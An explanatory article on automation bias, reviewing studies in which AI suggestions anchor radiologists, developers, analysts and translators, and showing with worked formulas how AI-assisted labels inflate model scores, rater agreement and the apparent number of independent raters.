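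| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had practiced for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, which publishes the journal. They still gave the wrong category in more than half of the cases with a wrong suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that made a case look more serious than it was.

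These gaps overstate the harm from wrong suggestions. Every radiologist saw a suggestion for every image, so the study can compare right suggestions with wrong ones but has no unaided readings as a baseline. Part of the 60-point gap for inexperienced readers presumably exists because right suggestions raised their accuracy above what they would have managed alone. The ten correct suggestions at the start may also have built more trust than the system deserved, and the sample included only five experts.

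Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made the missing comparison between reading with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then read them again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. For the 14 cancers that the system missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% to 39%. With AI, readers also moved their eyes to new points slightly less often on those images, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

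Wrong suggestions did not always mislead readers, though. For 14 healthy cases that the system had flagged, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the system's marks had suspicion scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. A low score may have reassured them. Readers could also have become more reluctant in general to call patients back for tests in the second round, which would explain both results and is hard to rule out with so few cases.

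*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which wrong AI estimates misled radiology residents much less if they had more training. Twenty residents read invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Early-stage residents recommended the correct next step 77.3% of the time when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. For residents near the end of their training, the figures were 90.7% and 89.3%.

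This seems to contradict the mammography experiment, where even long experience did not prevent large errors, but the tasks differed. The residents read written findings instead of having to spot something in an image, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. The advanced residents evidently noticed, since their median confidence in the wrong estimates was one out of five, compared with three for the early-stage group. Expertise probably helps most when it lets someone recognize that a suggestion is wrong, and less when the evidence is faint.

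Effects were smaller in a study of X-rays of arms and hands. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, had 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones give their own answer before they saw the AI's. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.3 among qualified radiographers. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13.0 points among students and 14.7 among qualified radiographers. Students reported changing their minds after seeing the AI's diagnosis in 33% of cases, and qualified radiographers in 19%.

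Participants in that study followed the AI less than the radiologists followed theirs. This may have been because they had already committed to an answer, or because the AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations and their trust in it fell as they went along. However, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review, describes clinicians who followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. Another review, *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), cites a trial in which wrong advice misled doctors who had been trained in how AI works.

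### When the assistant is rarely wrong

As assistants improve, raters encounter fewer errors but probably miss a larger share of them, for two reasons. First, operators do less checking of their own as an automated system fails less often, according to decades of research summarized in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026). Second, rare things are harder to find even for someone who is looking. Jeremy Wolfe, who studies visual search at Harvard, told Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that people who read medical scans miss a larger share of disease cases as the disease becomes less common among those they screen.

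The first reason can be perfectly rational. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, sets out a model in which a reviewer gains 1 for a correct decision and can pay a cost C to check the case and be sure of getting it right. Checking yields 1 − C. Following advice that is right with probability P yields P on average. The reviewer therefore checks only if

1 − P > C

that is, if the chance of an error is greater than the cost of looking for it. If C is 0.15, a reviewer checks every case from an assistant that is right 75% of the time and gets them all right. With an assistant that is right 90% of the time, the reviewer stops checking, and accuracy falls to 90%. In practice, checking rarely guarantees the right answer, but Dell’Acqua argues that the tension remains without that assumption.

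Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications and judged whether the candidates were good enough at mathematics. Some had an AI that was right about 85% of the time, some had one that was right about 75% of the time, and others had a perfect AI or none. Recruiters knew the quality of their AI. Compared with those who had the 75% version, recruiters with the 85% version spent less time on each application and more often simply followed the recommendation. Dell'Acqua reports that their judgments were also less accurate.

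The result for accuracy is weak. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's regressions that recruiters made correct decisions 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the weaker AI and 74.4% with the stronger one. The difference was clearer in a score that also accounted for recruiters' confidence, but it was barely statistically significant. The instructions also described the stronger AI more favorably, so the wording may have influenced recruiters as much as the numbers did. Collins is more confident in the findings on time and effort.

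The letter-search experiments are a more direct test, because Matzen and colleagues varied how often the assistant was right while keeping the task the same. The first experiment with boxes used six levels of accuracy, from 50% to 95%. Workers almost always noticed a false box when the assistant was right half the time, but significantly less often when it was right 95% of the time. This looks like complacency, because checking a box takes only a glance.

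Three further experiments did not consistently reproduce the result. In one, workers caught false boxes least often when the assistant was least accurate. The later experiments did not require participants to have the same record of good work, and these participants missed many errors at every level of assistant accuracy, which may have hidden an effect. Rare errors are also hard to study. A worker whose assistant was right on 95% of 120 images saw only two false boxes without a T, so each group's average came from very few cases per person.

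With a more accurate assistant, workers can miss a larger share of the errors but leave fewer of them in the data. In the first experiment with boxes, the 70% assistant left 12 Ts unmarked for each worker, and workers missed 34% of these, or about four on average. The 90% assistant left four unmarked, and workers missed 48%, or about two on average.

### How accuracy can rise while raters catch fewer errors

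Suppose a rater sorts 1,000 comments into two classes and gets 80% right without help. The assistant is right on 90%, the two make errors independently, and the anchoring strength δ is 0.4.

The assistant is wrong on 100 comments. Without suggestions, the rater would label 80 of them correctly. With suggestions, the rater mislabels 40% of those 80, and so catches 48 of the assistant's errors.

The assistant is right on the other 900 comments. The rater alone would get 720 of these right and 180 wrong. Accepting the suggestion in 40% of the 180 cases adds 72 correct labels, for a total of 792. The rater now gets 792 + 48 = 840 comments right, so accuracy rises from 80% to 84%, which is still lower than the 90% the assistant would have achieved alone.

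For any task with two possible labels, if r is the rater's accuracy alone and a is the assistant's, then

accuracy with suggestions = r + δ(a − r)

The rater moves a fraction δ of the way from r to a. Any deference lowers accuracy if the assistant is worse than the rater. If the assistant is better, accuracy keeps rising with δ until δ reaches 1, where accuracy is 90% and the rater catches no errors.

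In real studies, AI assistance often improves accuracy even though people miss some of its errors. In the letter search, the group without boxes averaged 80% accuracy, and accuracy was higher at every level of assistance, even when the assistant was right only half the time. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an assistant that improved pathologists' overall performance but led them to follow wrong suggestions on hard cases. The largest example is a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 participants, which Sánchez reviews. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the false-alarm rate did not rise. Sánchez notes that the evidence of harm comes from smaller or less rigorous studies.

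People can also lose accuracy by ignoring good advice, which is called under-reliance. A reviewer who worried only about missed errors would overlook this problem. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez cites, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly better than the 74% of doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

The formula assumes that raters accept right and wrong suggestions equally readily. A rater who can tell them apart may do better than the assistant. In the example, someone who accepted 80% of the right suggestions they would otherwise have rejected, but only 20% of the wrong ones, would get 928 comments right and catch 64 of the assistant's 100 errors. Raters' own knowledge is most useful for telling right suggestions from wrong ones, but they can't use it when errors are hard to check.

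It is also generous to assume that the rater and the assistant make errors independently, because comments that confuse the assistant are likely to confuse people too. Suppose that the rater, working alone, would still label 80% of all comments correctly, but only 40 of the 100 that the assistant gets wrong. With a δ of 0.4, the rater would then catch 24 of the assistant's errors instead of 48. Overall accuracy would still be 84%, so tracking accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

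## What happens when raters start from an AI-written draft

In open-ended work, such as reviewing a program for bugs or listing the topics in an interview, a rater has to find the things worth mentioning before judging them, and an AI-written draft supplies some of them in advance. Suggested labels are different because the question is already on the form. If a rater has to mark a comment as abusive or not, a bad suggestion may lead to the wrong answer, but the rater still considers the question.

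A rater can keep, change or delete each point in a draft, but must search the material to add a missing one. A rater who relies on the draft to show where the problems are can correct every point in it and still miss every problem it omits, as with the unmarked Ts in the letter search.

### Code reviews that began with ChatGPT's comments

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues tested this with 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience. The developers reviewed short Java or Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, such as a maze generator and a to-do list. The researchers had planted 48 faults across 12 programs, ranging from duplicated code and misleading documentation to logic bugs, but avoided faults that were too obvious, such as a bug that crashes the program.

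The analysis covers 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, the developers started without a draft. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4) and could delete, reword or add comments. In the third, they started from a draft that listed every planted fault. The researchers wrote that draft themselves, had ChatGPT rephrase it, and told the developers it was automatically generated.

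| | No draft | ChatGPT's draft | Draft with every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the draft (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Issues kept from the draft (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted faults in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Different lines with a comment, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
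| Time per review (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

ChatGPT's draft reviews identified 42% of the planted faults on average. Developers who started from these drafts found barely more than that, and about as many as developers who had no draft. Their reviews were longer, mostly because of minor points. Two developers from outside the experiment rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted faults averaged 2.2, the other issues that unaided reviewers found averaged 1.8, and ChatGPT's other issues averaged 1.6. In one case, ChatGPT recommended adding comments to code that was already fairly clear. It missed a bug that made a program convert numbers to hexadecimal with base 8 instead of 16.

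Unaided reviewers found about half of the faults, and ChatGPT's draft covered 42%. If reviewers given the draft had also found half of the remaining 58%, they would have reached roughly 71%. They reached only 50%, which implies that they found about one in seven of the faults ChatGPT had missed.

That 71% is probably too optimistic, because people may miss the same faults that ChatGPT missed. At the extreme, reviewers working without the draft might have found every fault that ChatGPT found and very few others. In that case, the draft would have been useless to them, but it would not have made them search less.

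The lines that the reviewers commented on are better evidence of a narrower search. Each review covered about as many lines with a draft as without one, but the reviews that began with ChatGPT's draft covered 371 different lines in total, compared with 484 for those that began with nothing. Reviewers who started from the same draft tended to comment on the same lines more than unaided reviewers did. Some of this overlap is automatic, since a comment that two reviewers keep stays on the same line. Even so, a team that hires a second reviewer to catch what the first one missed gets less for its money if both start from the same draft.

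Reviews took longer on average with a draft, although the difference was not statistically significant and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 time measurements. Even an entirely correct draft gave reviewers comments to read, understand and check against the code. Drafts also did not make reviewers clearly more confident.

With only 24 reviews per condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. In the researchers' statistical model, the estimated effect of ChatGPT's draft on the odds of reporting a planted fault is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from about half the odds to about double. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model would probably find more of these faults, leaving reviewers fewer omissions to catch. The condition with the complete draft doesn't show whether reviewers would catch a larger share of those omissions, because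 it left no planted faults for them to find.

### Analysts who started from a list of topics

A draft can also change what people think the finished work should look like. In *The LLM Effect*, experts agreed more with a language model when they saw its labels. Before that labeling, the four policy experts had drawn up the list of topics by reading transcripts of interviews about AI policy in India. Two worked without AI help. The other two received a list of 22 topics from GPT-4 and transcripts in which GPT-4 had marked where each topic came up.

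The unaided experts found 14 and 21 topics, which they combined into a list of 27. The experts who had GPT-4's list found 14 and 12 topics, and settled on 12. They mostly grouped or removed GPT-4's topics and seldom added new ones.

All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4's list did not include five of these in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. None took up much of the interviews, but the experts insisted on keeping policing and surveillance, presumably because a brief remark about police surveillance can matter more to a policy analyst than pages about innovation. If all four had started from GPT-4's list, they might well have left out these five topics without noticing.

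The contrast between 27 topics and 12 overstates the effect, however. One expert in each pair listed 14 topics, so the difference between the individual lists comes only from the other expert in each pair. The pair with GPT-4's list also had 20 different topics before they merged or dropped some, while the unaided pair combined their lists and removed only the duplicates. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how each pair liked to organize its work.

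*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with six analysts and 23 improvement plans by school principals in Missouri. For the first 11 plans, the analysts worked in three pairs. The pair without help produced 15 topics. A pair given the AI's list of eight topics also produced eight, and a pair given the same list with a warning about anchoring produced 11. All six analysts agreed on a final list of 13 topics. The AI's list lacked five of these, including attendance and classroom environment.

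The overlap between the lists doesn't fit very well with the analysts having copied the AI. The pair given the AI's list without a warning shared only three topics with it, while the unaided pair shared four and the pair with the warning shared seven. Perhaps the draft influenced how many topics the analysts thought they needed and how broad to make them, more than it influenced which topics they chose. With two people per condition, the differences could also come from personal style.

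The analysts then applied the final list to 12 new plans, each working both with and without the AI's labels. They agreed with the AI 55% of the time when they worked alone, 73% when they saw its labels and 71% when they also saw the warning, so the warning made almost no difference. More generally, a reminder that AI was involved may not lead to better checking. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study of 32 software practitioners. They looked longer at code labelled as AI-written, but their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading.

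The two topic studies found different effects on speed. In *The LLM Effect*, experts assigning topics got through 225 words a minute with GPT-4's labels and 96 without them, excluding one expert who was interrupted. The school analysts were no faster with the AI's labels, at 71 words a minute compared with 74 without them. They reached 90 with the warning, but they always did that condition last, so practice could explain the increase.

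### Translators who edited the AI's error marks

The best evidence that raters can work from a draft and still notice what it lacks comes from research on translation. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) hired 21 professional translators to judge translations from English into German, their native language. The raters marked each faulty stretch of text in a short passage as a minor or major error, then scored the whole passage from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, a GPT-4-based system had already marked possible errors. Raters could remove, change or add marks, and they always chose the score themselves.

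To check whether raters still read the text, the researchers put nonsense into some of the translations. For example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with "squirrels are never". The AI's marks did not cover the nonsense, but raters who started with those marks still marked it in 71% of cases, compared with 56% for raters who started without any marks.

The translators also became more careful after seeing such a mistake. They accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before the nonsense and 73% in the document just after it. They made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not gradually start accepting everything.

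The scores are less reassuring, because raters who had the AI's marks were less likely to score the version with nonsense below the original. They did so in 76% of cases, compared with 86% when they worked without help. The gap between the two versions shrank because raters with the AI's marks gave the originals lower scores, 75.8 on average instead of 79.5. The versions with nonsense averaged 52.6 either way.

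The same thing happened across the whole set of translations. Raters marked 0.45 errors per passage without the AI's marks and 1.63 with them, close to the AI's own 1.51. The average score fell from 81.8 to 76.7. Zouhar and colleagues suggest that the AI's marks drew raters' attention to what was wrong with a translation. The time per marked error fell from 71 to 31 seconds, mainly because raters marked so many more errors. The time per passage fell only from 58 to 52 seconds.

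It is hard to say how many of the additional errors were real. The AI tended to mark too many errors, and raters probably let some of its false marks stand. But unaided raters also miss many errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) asked professional translators who regularly do this work to review their own earlier marks. The translators marked additional errors equal to 30% to 41% of their original count. The lower scores in the assisted condition could therefore reflect both bias and the correction of errors that unaided raters would have missed. If all translations lost the same number of points, comparisons between translation systems would still be valid. But Zouhar and colleagues warn that their method favors systems built on the same language model as the assistant, and in their data both the assistant and the raters it helped ranked a GPT-4 system first.

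Riley and colleagues also had the translators edit marks from two AI systems, including the one Zouhar and colleagues used, without telling them where the marks came from. Translators who started without a draft marked 2.7 times as many errors as the AI systems did.

The translators made up for the sparse drafts by adding about two new marks for each one the AI had made, though they also deleted a quarter or slightly more of the AI's marks. They ended up with roughly 2.5 to 2.8 times as many marks as the AI, about the same number as when they started from scratch. Their work also agreed better with a careful second pass by other people than first-pass marks did, and it took slightly less time.

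Only some of the translators had trouble with false error marks. The researchers picked random words that nobody had considered wrong and marked them as major errors. On average, translators left 13% of these marks unchanged for Chinese to English and 25% for English to German. The medians were lower, at 9% and 14%, because a few people accepted far more than the rest. One of them kept 79%, and anyone who looked only at the average would miss such a rater.

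### Why the translators noticed more than the developers

Comparing the 71% for translation with the 50% for code reveals little because the planted errors differed so much. Squirrels in a sentence about a meeting are obvious to any reader. The faults in the programs were subtle by design, and some required the developer to work out what the code was supposed to do. It still needs explaining why a draft did not make the translators worse at finding what it had missed, while the developers apparently searched less.

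The length of the material probably explains much of the difference. The passages in Zouhar and colleagues' study averaged 18 words, so a rater who looked at one of the AI's marks had practically read the rest as well. A developer who goes from one comment to the next in a 500-line program can skip most of it, and so can the experts, whose interviews each lasted about an hour.

The separate final score may also have helped, because nobody can sensibly score a whole translation after reading only the marked words. But raters chose that score right after editing the AI's marks, and the average score fell by five points. Automation bias therefore can't be ruled out as an explanation for the scores' consistency, although Zouhar and colleagues argue that it can be, since the raters alone assign the scores.

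Zouhar and colleagues chose an assistant that marks too much because people can remove a false mark faster than they can search a text for a missing one. This reasoning is sensible and fits the code experiment, where ChatGPT's drafts left out more than half of the planted faults. It can't be the whole explanation, though, because Riley and colleagues' translators did well with drafts that contained far too little. Whether a draft includes too much also depends on the rater. Both translation studies used the same AI system, which marked many more errors than one group found alone but far fewer than the other group did.

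Expertise does not explain the differences between the studies' results very well either. The developers had years of experience, most of them had reviewed code before, and the interview analysts specialized in policy. But habit may matter. Riley and colleagues' translators mark errors for a living and presumably know how many to expect in a page of news, so a draft with almost no errors marked would look unfinished to them. Nobody has a similar sense of how many topics an interview about AI policy should contain.

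Experience helps raters more clearly when the draft contains false points. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without AI marks, some of which falsely flagged harmless features of the blood vessels. Inexperienced readers called the scans with false marks unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers did so in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each group made only 30 such readings, but the difference between the groups is large. A draft that includes too many points is therefore safer with experts than with beginners, who may accept too many of them.

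### Editing answers that an AI has written

Sometimes raters correct a complete AI-written draft, much as doctors do when they edit AI-written replies to patients. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes an experiment by Biro and others in which 20 primary care physicians edited draft replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to Epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, and physicians submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unchanged. Yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

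These figures show that a physician's signature does little to guarantee that a reply is free of errors, although they don't show how many mistakes the physicians would have made in replies they wrote themselves. If a developer collected such replies as examples of good medical answers, many of the errors would enter the training data as a physician's work.

A small study of X-ray and scan reports had a better result. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), radiologists worked faster from drafts that the researchers had written to imitate an AI's than from a standard template. They were no less accurate, although some of the drafts contained deliberate errors. With about 30 reports in each condition, the researchers could easily have missed a modest rise in errors, and they call for a larger trial. Radiologists can also check a draft against the image in front of them,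 without relying on memory.

Omissions are again the harder problem in clinical notes drafted by AI. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on systems that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. One set of estimates it cites puts invented content at 1.5% of the sentences in the notes and omissions at 3.5% of the sentences in the transcript. About one in six omissions was serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. O'Kane and colleagues, too, suspect that omissions are particularly hard to spot. Checking the notes still helps a lot, and in one study it cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

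In practice, many clinicians ignore bad drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals in a New York health system, who used only 19.4% of the replies an AI drafted for them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found similarly low use in other hospitals. Clinicians almost always had to edit the drafts they used, and the drafts did not consistently save time. Dartmouth researchers likewise found in *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that errors and unnecessary details gave physicians more to edit.

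Clinicians' freedom to discard a draft may protect the quality of these replies, since they can edit only the drafts that are nearly right. The physicians in Biro's experiment were given a draft for every message and asked to edit it, which is closer to the position of a paid rater. A project could also let its raters discard a draft and start again, but it would have to pay them for the extra time. Otherwise, a rater on a fixed rate per item would lose money by rejecting a bad draft.

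## Why AI-assisted labels inflate agreement and model scores

When raters create labels by correcting a model's output, and a developer then scores the same model against those labels, any mistake the raters didn't fix counts as a right answer. Another model that labels those items correctly loses points.

The founding experiment on this problem, *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016), studied parsers, programs that analyze the grammar of a sentence.

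### Two parsers and three sets of gold labels

A parser links each word to the word it depends on and names the relation between them. In "you need help", "help" depends on "need" as its object. Researchers who build collections of parsed sentences often save time by running a parser first and having people correct its output. Berzak and colleagues tested how this affects the labels, using 360 sentences (about 7,000 words) from essays by learners of English.

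The raters were five MIT students with majors or minors in linguistics. They had trained for two months and then spent five months labeling essays of the same kind. For each sentence, the researchers randomly picked four students to produce three sets of gold labels. For the human-made set, one student labeled the sentence from scratch and another reviewed the result. A third corrected the output of a parser called Turbo, and the fourth corrected the output of another parser, RBG.

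Reviewers did not know whether a person or a program had produced the labels. To approve a word's labels, they had to delete a mark beside the word, so labels they left untouched were not approved by default. The default effect is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The table gives the percentage of words for which each parser found both the right link and the right relation, according to each set of gold labels.

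| Parser | Human-made labels | Labels edited from Turbo's output | Labels edited from RBG's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turbo | 82.29 | 89.16 | 84.42 |
| RBG | 82.05 | 84.86 | 87.87 |

The Turbo and RBG parsers scored almost the same on the human-made labels, but each beat the other on labels edited from its own output, Turbo by 4.3 points and RBG by 3.5. Progress in the field came in small increments, so either gap would have looked like a clear win.

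Each parser also scored two to three points higher on labels edited from the other's output than on the human-made ones. The two parsers agreed with each other on 87.34% of words, more often than either agreed with people. When a reviewer left one of Turbo's mistakes in place, RBG had often made the same mistake and got credit for it too.

### Why the apparent drop in errors equals δ

The size of the inflation follows from the anchoring strength δ, by the same formula as for a single suggested label. If a model agrees with blind raters on a share a of the items, its score against labels from raters who have seen its output is

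δ + (1 − δ)a

The model's true error rate is 1 − a, but only (1 − δ)(1 − a) of the items are still counted as errors, so the error rate appears to fall by the fraction δ. Turbo's errors fell from 17.71% of words to 10.84%, a reduction of 39%, and RBG's fell by 32%. If anchoring caused the whole reduction, δ was 0.39 for Turbo and 0.32 for RBG, well within the range Schmarje and colleagues measured for images.

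The measured error rate falls by the same proportion however good the model is. With a δ of 0.4, a model that is wrong 20% of the time appears to be wrong 12% of the time, and one that is wrong 2% of the time appears to be wrong 1.2% of the time. A score can also improve while the model stays the same. If raters come to trust the assistant more and δ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the measured score of a model with a true score of 80% rises from 84% to 88%.

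A rival model's score depends on how much it resembles the assistant. If the rival agrees with blind raters on a share b of the items and with the assistant on a share c, its measured score is

(1 − δ)b + δc

This formula predicts that RBG would score 84.1 on the labels edited from Turbo's output, and that Turbo would score 83.9 on those edited from RBG's. The actual scores were slightly higher, at 84.9 and 84.4, possibly because reviewers accepted a label more readily when it was plausible enough for both parsers to choose it.

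The rival gains from the edited labels only if c is greater than b, that is, if it agrees with the assistant more often than with people. A better model that makes different mistakes can score lower than the assistant. Suppose the assistant's true score is 80%, the rival's is 85%, and the two agree on 75% of the items. With a δ of 0.4, the assistant scores 88% on the edited labels and the rival scores 81%.

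A perfect model, one that always gives the label blind raters would have given, can score lower than the assistant on the edited labels. It fails to match δ(1 − a) of them, while the assistant fails to match (1 − δ)(1 − a). The assistant therefore scores higher when δ is above 0.5, as it was for the plankton images.

AI-assisted labels inflate language models' scores in the same way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that GPT-4's F1 rose when the gold labels came from workers who had seen the model's suggestions.

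### Whether the parsers had earned their higher scores

The formula counts the blind raters' labels as correct. If a parser was sometimes right where people had made mistakes, part of its higher score was deserved. To check this, Berzak and colleagues had the fifth student, who had not worked on the sentence, rank the competing labels without knowing where they came from.

These students preferred the human-made labels in 57% to 64% of the disagreements, depending on the parser and the type of label. They chose the human-made label 74% to 85% of the time when only one parser had produced the label that a reviewer approved, and 52% to 58% of the time when both parsers had produced it.

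So most of the harm came from mistakes that only one parser made. When both parsers disagreed with the people, the people were wrong almost as often as the parsers, so each parser probably deserved some of the points it gained on the other's labels. Berzak and colleagues suggest that people review the labels on which several parsers agree and label everything else from scratch.

The comparison somewhat favors the human-made labels, because two people had worked on each of those sentences and only one on each edited version. The 1993 experiment that popularized this way of working, for a collection called the Penn Treebank, found that edited labels were better than labels made from scratch, but nobody had reviewed the ones made from scratch. The students who ranked the labels had also trained alongside the people who made them, and may have shared their habits.

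A current language model makes fewer mistakes than a parser from 2016, so a larger share of its disagreements with raters will be the raters' mistakes. Its inflated score could even be closer to the truth than its score against blind labels. A developer can't tell from the edited labels whether it is, because they look the same either way.

### Why agreement stops being evidence of quality

Projects often have two people label the same items and treat high agreement as a sign of good labels, because if two people reach the same answer separately, something about the item probably led them to it. But if both saw the same AI suggestion, that could also be why they agree.

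Suppose that 60% of blind raters would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. Two raters would both say "yes" 36% of the time and both say "no" 16% of the time, so they would agree 52% of the time. If the assistant suggests "yes" to both, with a δ of 0.4, each says "yes" with probability 0.76 and they agree 64% of the time, although neither has learned anything new about the item. If it suggests "no", the less popular answer, they agree 54% of the time, still slightly more than without a suggestion.

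AI suggestions also inflate Cohen's kappa, a commonly used measure that corrects for chance agreement. Suppose "yes" is the more popular answer for half of the items and "no" for the other half, and the assistant always suggests the more popular answer. Chance agreement is 50% with or without suggestions, but kappa rises from (0.52 − 0.50)/0.50 = 0.04 for blind raters to 0.27 for raters who have seen the suggestions.

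In the Penn Treebank experiment, raters agreed on 92.8% of words when they labeled parts of speech from scratch and on 96.5% when they corrected a program's output. Anchoring may not explain the whole rise, because correcting slips also brings raters closer together. Berzak and colleagues had two students label each sentence from scratch and two others each review one of the versions. Agreement on parts of speech rose from 94.8% to 95.7%, even though the reviewers had no shared suggestion. That rise is much smaller than the Penn Treebank's, but these students were more experienced and had less room to improve.

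Shared suggestions can also make a model agree with raters more often than raters agree with one another. In the example where the assistant suggests the less popular answer, raters who haven't seen the suggestion agree with the assistant 40% of the time and with one another 52% of the time. After seeing it, raters agree with the assistant 64% of the time and with one another 54% of the time.

In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two people checked a language model's labels for the emotions that Polish texts might evoke. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the model scored 0.82 and 0.80 with the two people, who scored 0.79 with each other. The team had also tried blind labeling, in which people didn't see the model's labels, but it took about 50% longer and agreement was slightly lower, so they went back to having people correct the model's labels. The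 small drop suggests that anchoring may have been weak in this task. But lower agreement was not a good reason to give up blind labeling, because agreement would also fall if people stopped copying the model.

*HOLogicBench* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, is more careful with such figures. A human reviewer checked a model's notes on 64 answers and agreed with the model in 57 cases about whether the answer contained a definite error. The paper says that because the reviewer could see the notes, the result measures neither the notes' accuracy nor agreement between independent people.

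### The effective number of raters

When raters tend to make the same mistakes, five of them provide less information than five independent raters. A formula from survey statistics estimates how much less. If n raters are equally reliable and the correlation between any two raters' errors is ρ, the effective number of raters is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by n. If the raters' errors have a correlation of ρ, they cancel out less, and the variance of the average is 1 + (n − 1)ρ times as large. The effective number of raters is the number of independent raters whose average would have the same variance, which is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With ρ at 0.5, five raters count as 5/3, or about 1.7, independent raters. Adding more raters brings the effective number closer to 1/ρ, so even a thousand would count as just under two.

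Suggestions can create this correlation where there was none. In the earlier example, a rater is right 80% of the time alone, the assistant is right 90% of the time and δ is 0.4. Suppose five such raters label each comment, and their errors are independent without suggestions. With suggestions, each rater gets 12% of the comments wrong when the assistant is right and 52% when it is wrong. Their errors then have a correlation of about 0.11, so the five raters provide about as much information as 3.5 independent raters.

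| | Blind raters | Raters who see suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each rater | 80% | 84% |
| Agreement between two raters | 68% | 76% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote of five | 94.2% | 93.3% |
| Comments all five get wrong, per 10,000 | 3 | 38 |

Each rater becomes more accurate and the raters agree more, but the majority vote becomes slightly less accurate. All five raters choose the same wrong label about twelve times as often, and a project team is unlikely to recheck a unanimous label.

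Raters are not fully independent even when they work blind, because some items are hard for everyone. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used collections of language questions with 100 human labels each. Simulated panels of ten people, drawn from those labels, counted as 4.0 to 5.8 independent raters, while nine language models from seven model families counted as only 2.2 to 2.5. In one collection, all nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong.

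### Shared mistakes among AI and human raters

Berzak's results with two parsers and recent studies of language models suggest that giving each rater an assistant from a different company would only partly keep the raters independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they counted as only 1.4 independent judges. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

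The effective number measures how independent the models are, not how good they are. Adding weaker models to a group that included these three raised the effective number to 3.8, but the larger group's majority vote was 91.5% accurate, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

Ignoring the correlation between votes makes results look more certain than they are. Hossain and colleagues had five smaller models, each with two different prompts, cast ten votes on which of two sets of answers was better. When the researchers treated every vote as separate evidence, they found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples of 100 items. When they counted each item once, they found one in 52%. A project that counts five AI-assisted raters as five independent opinions makes the same mistake.

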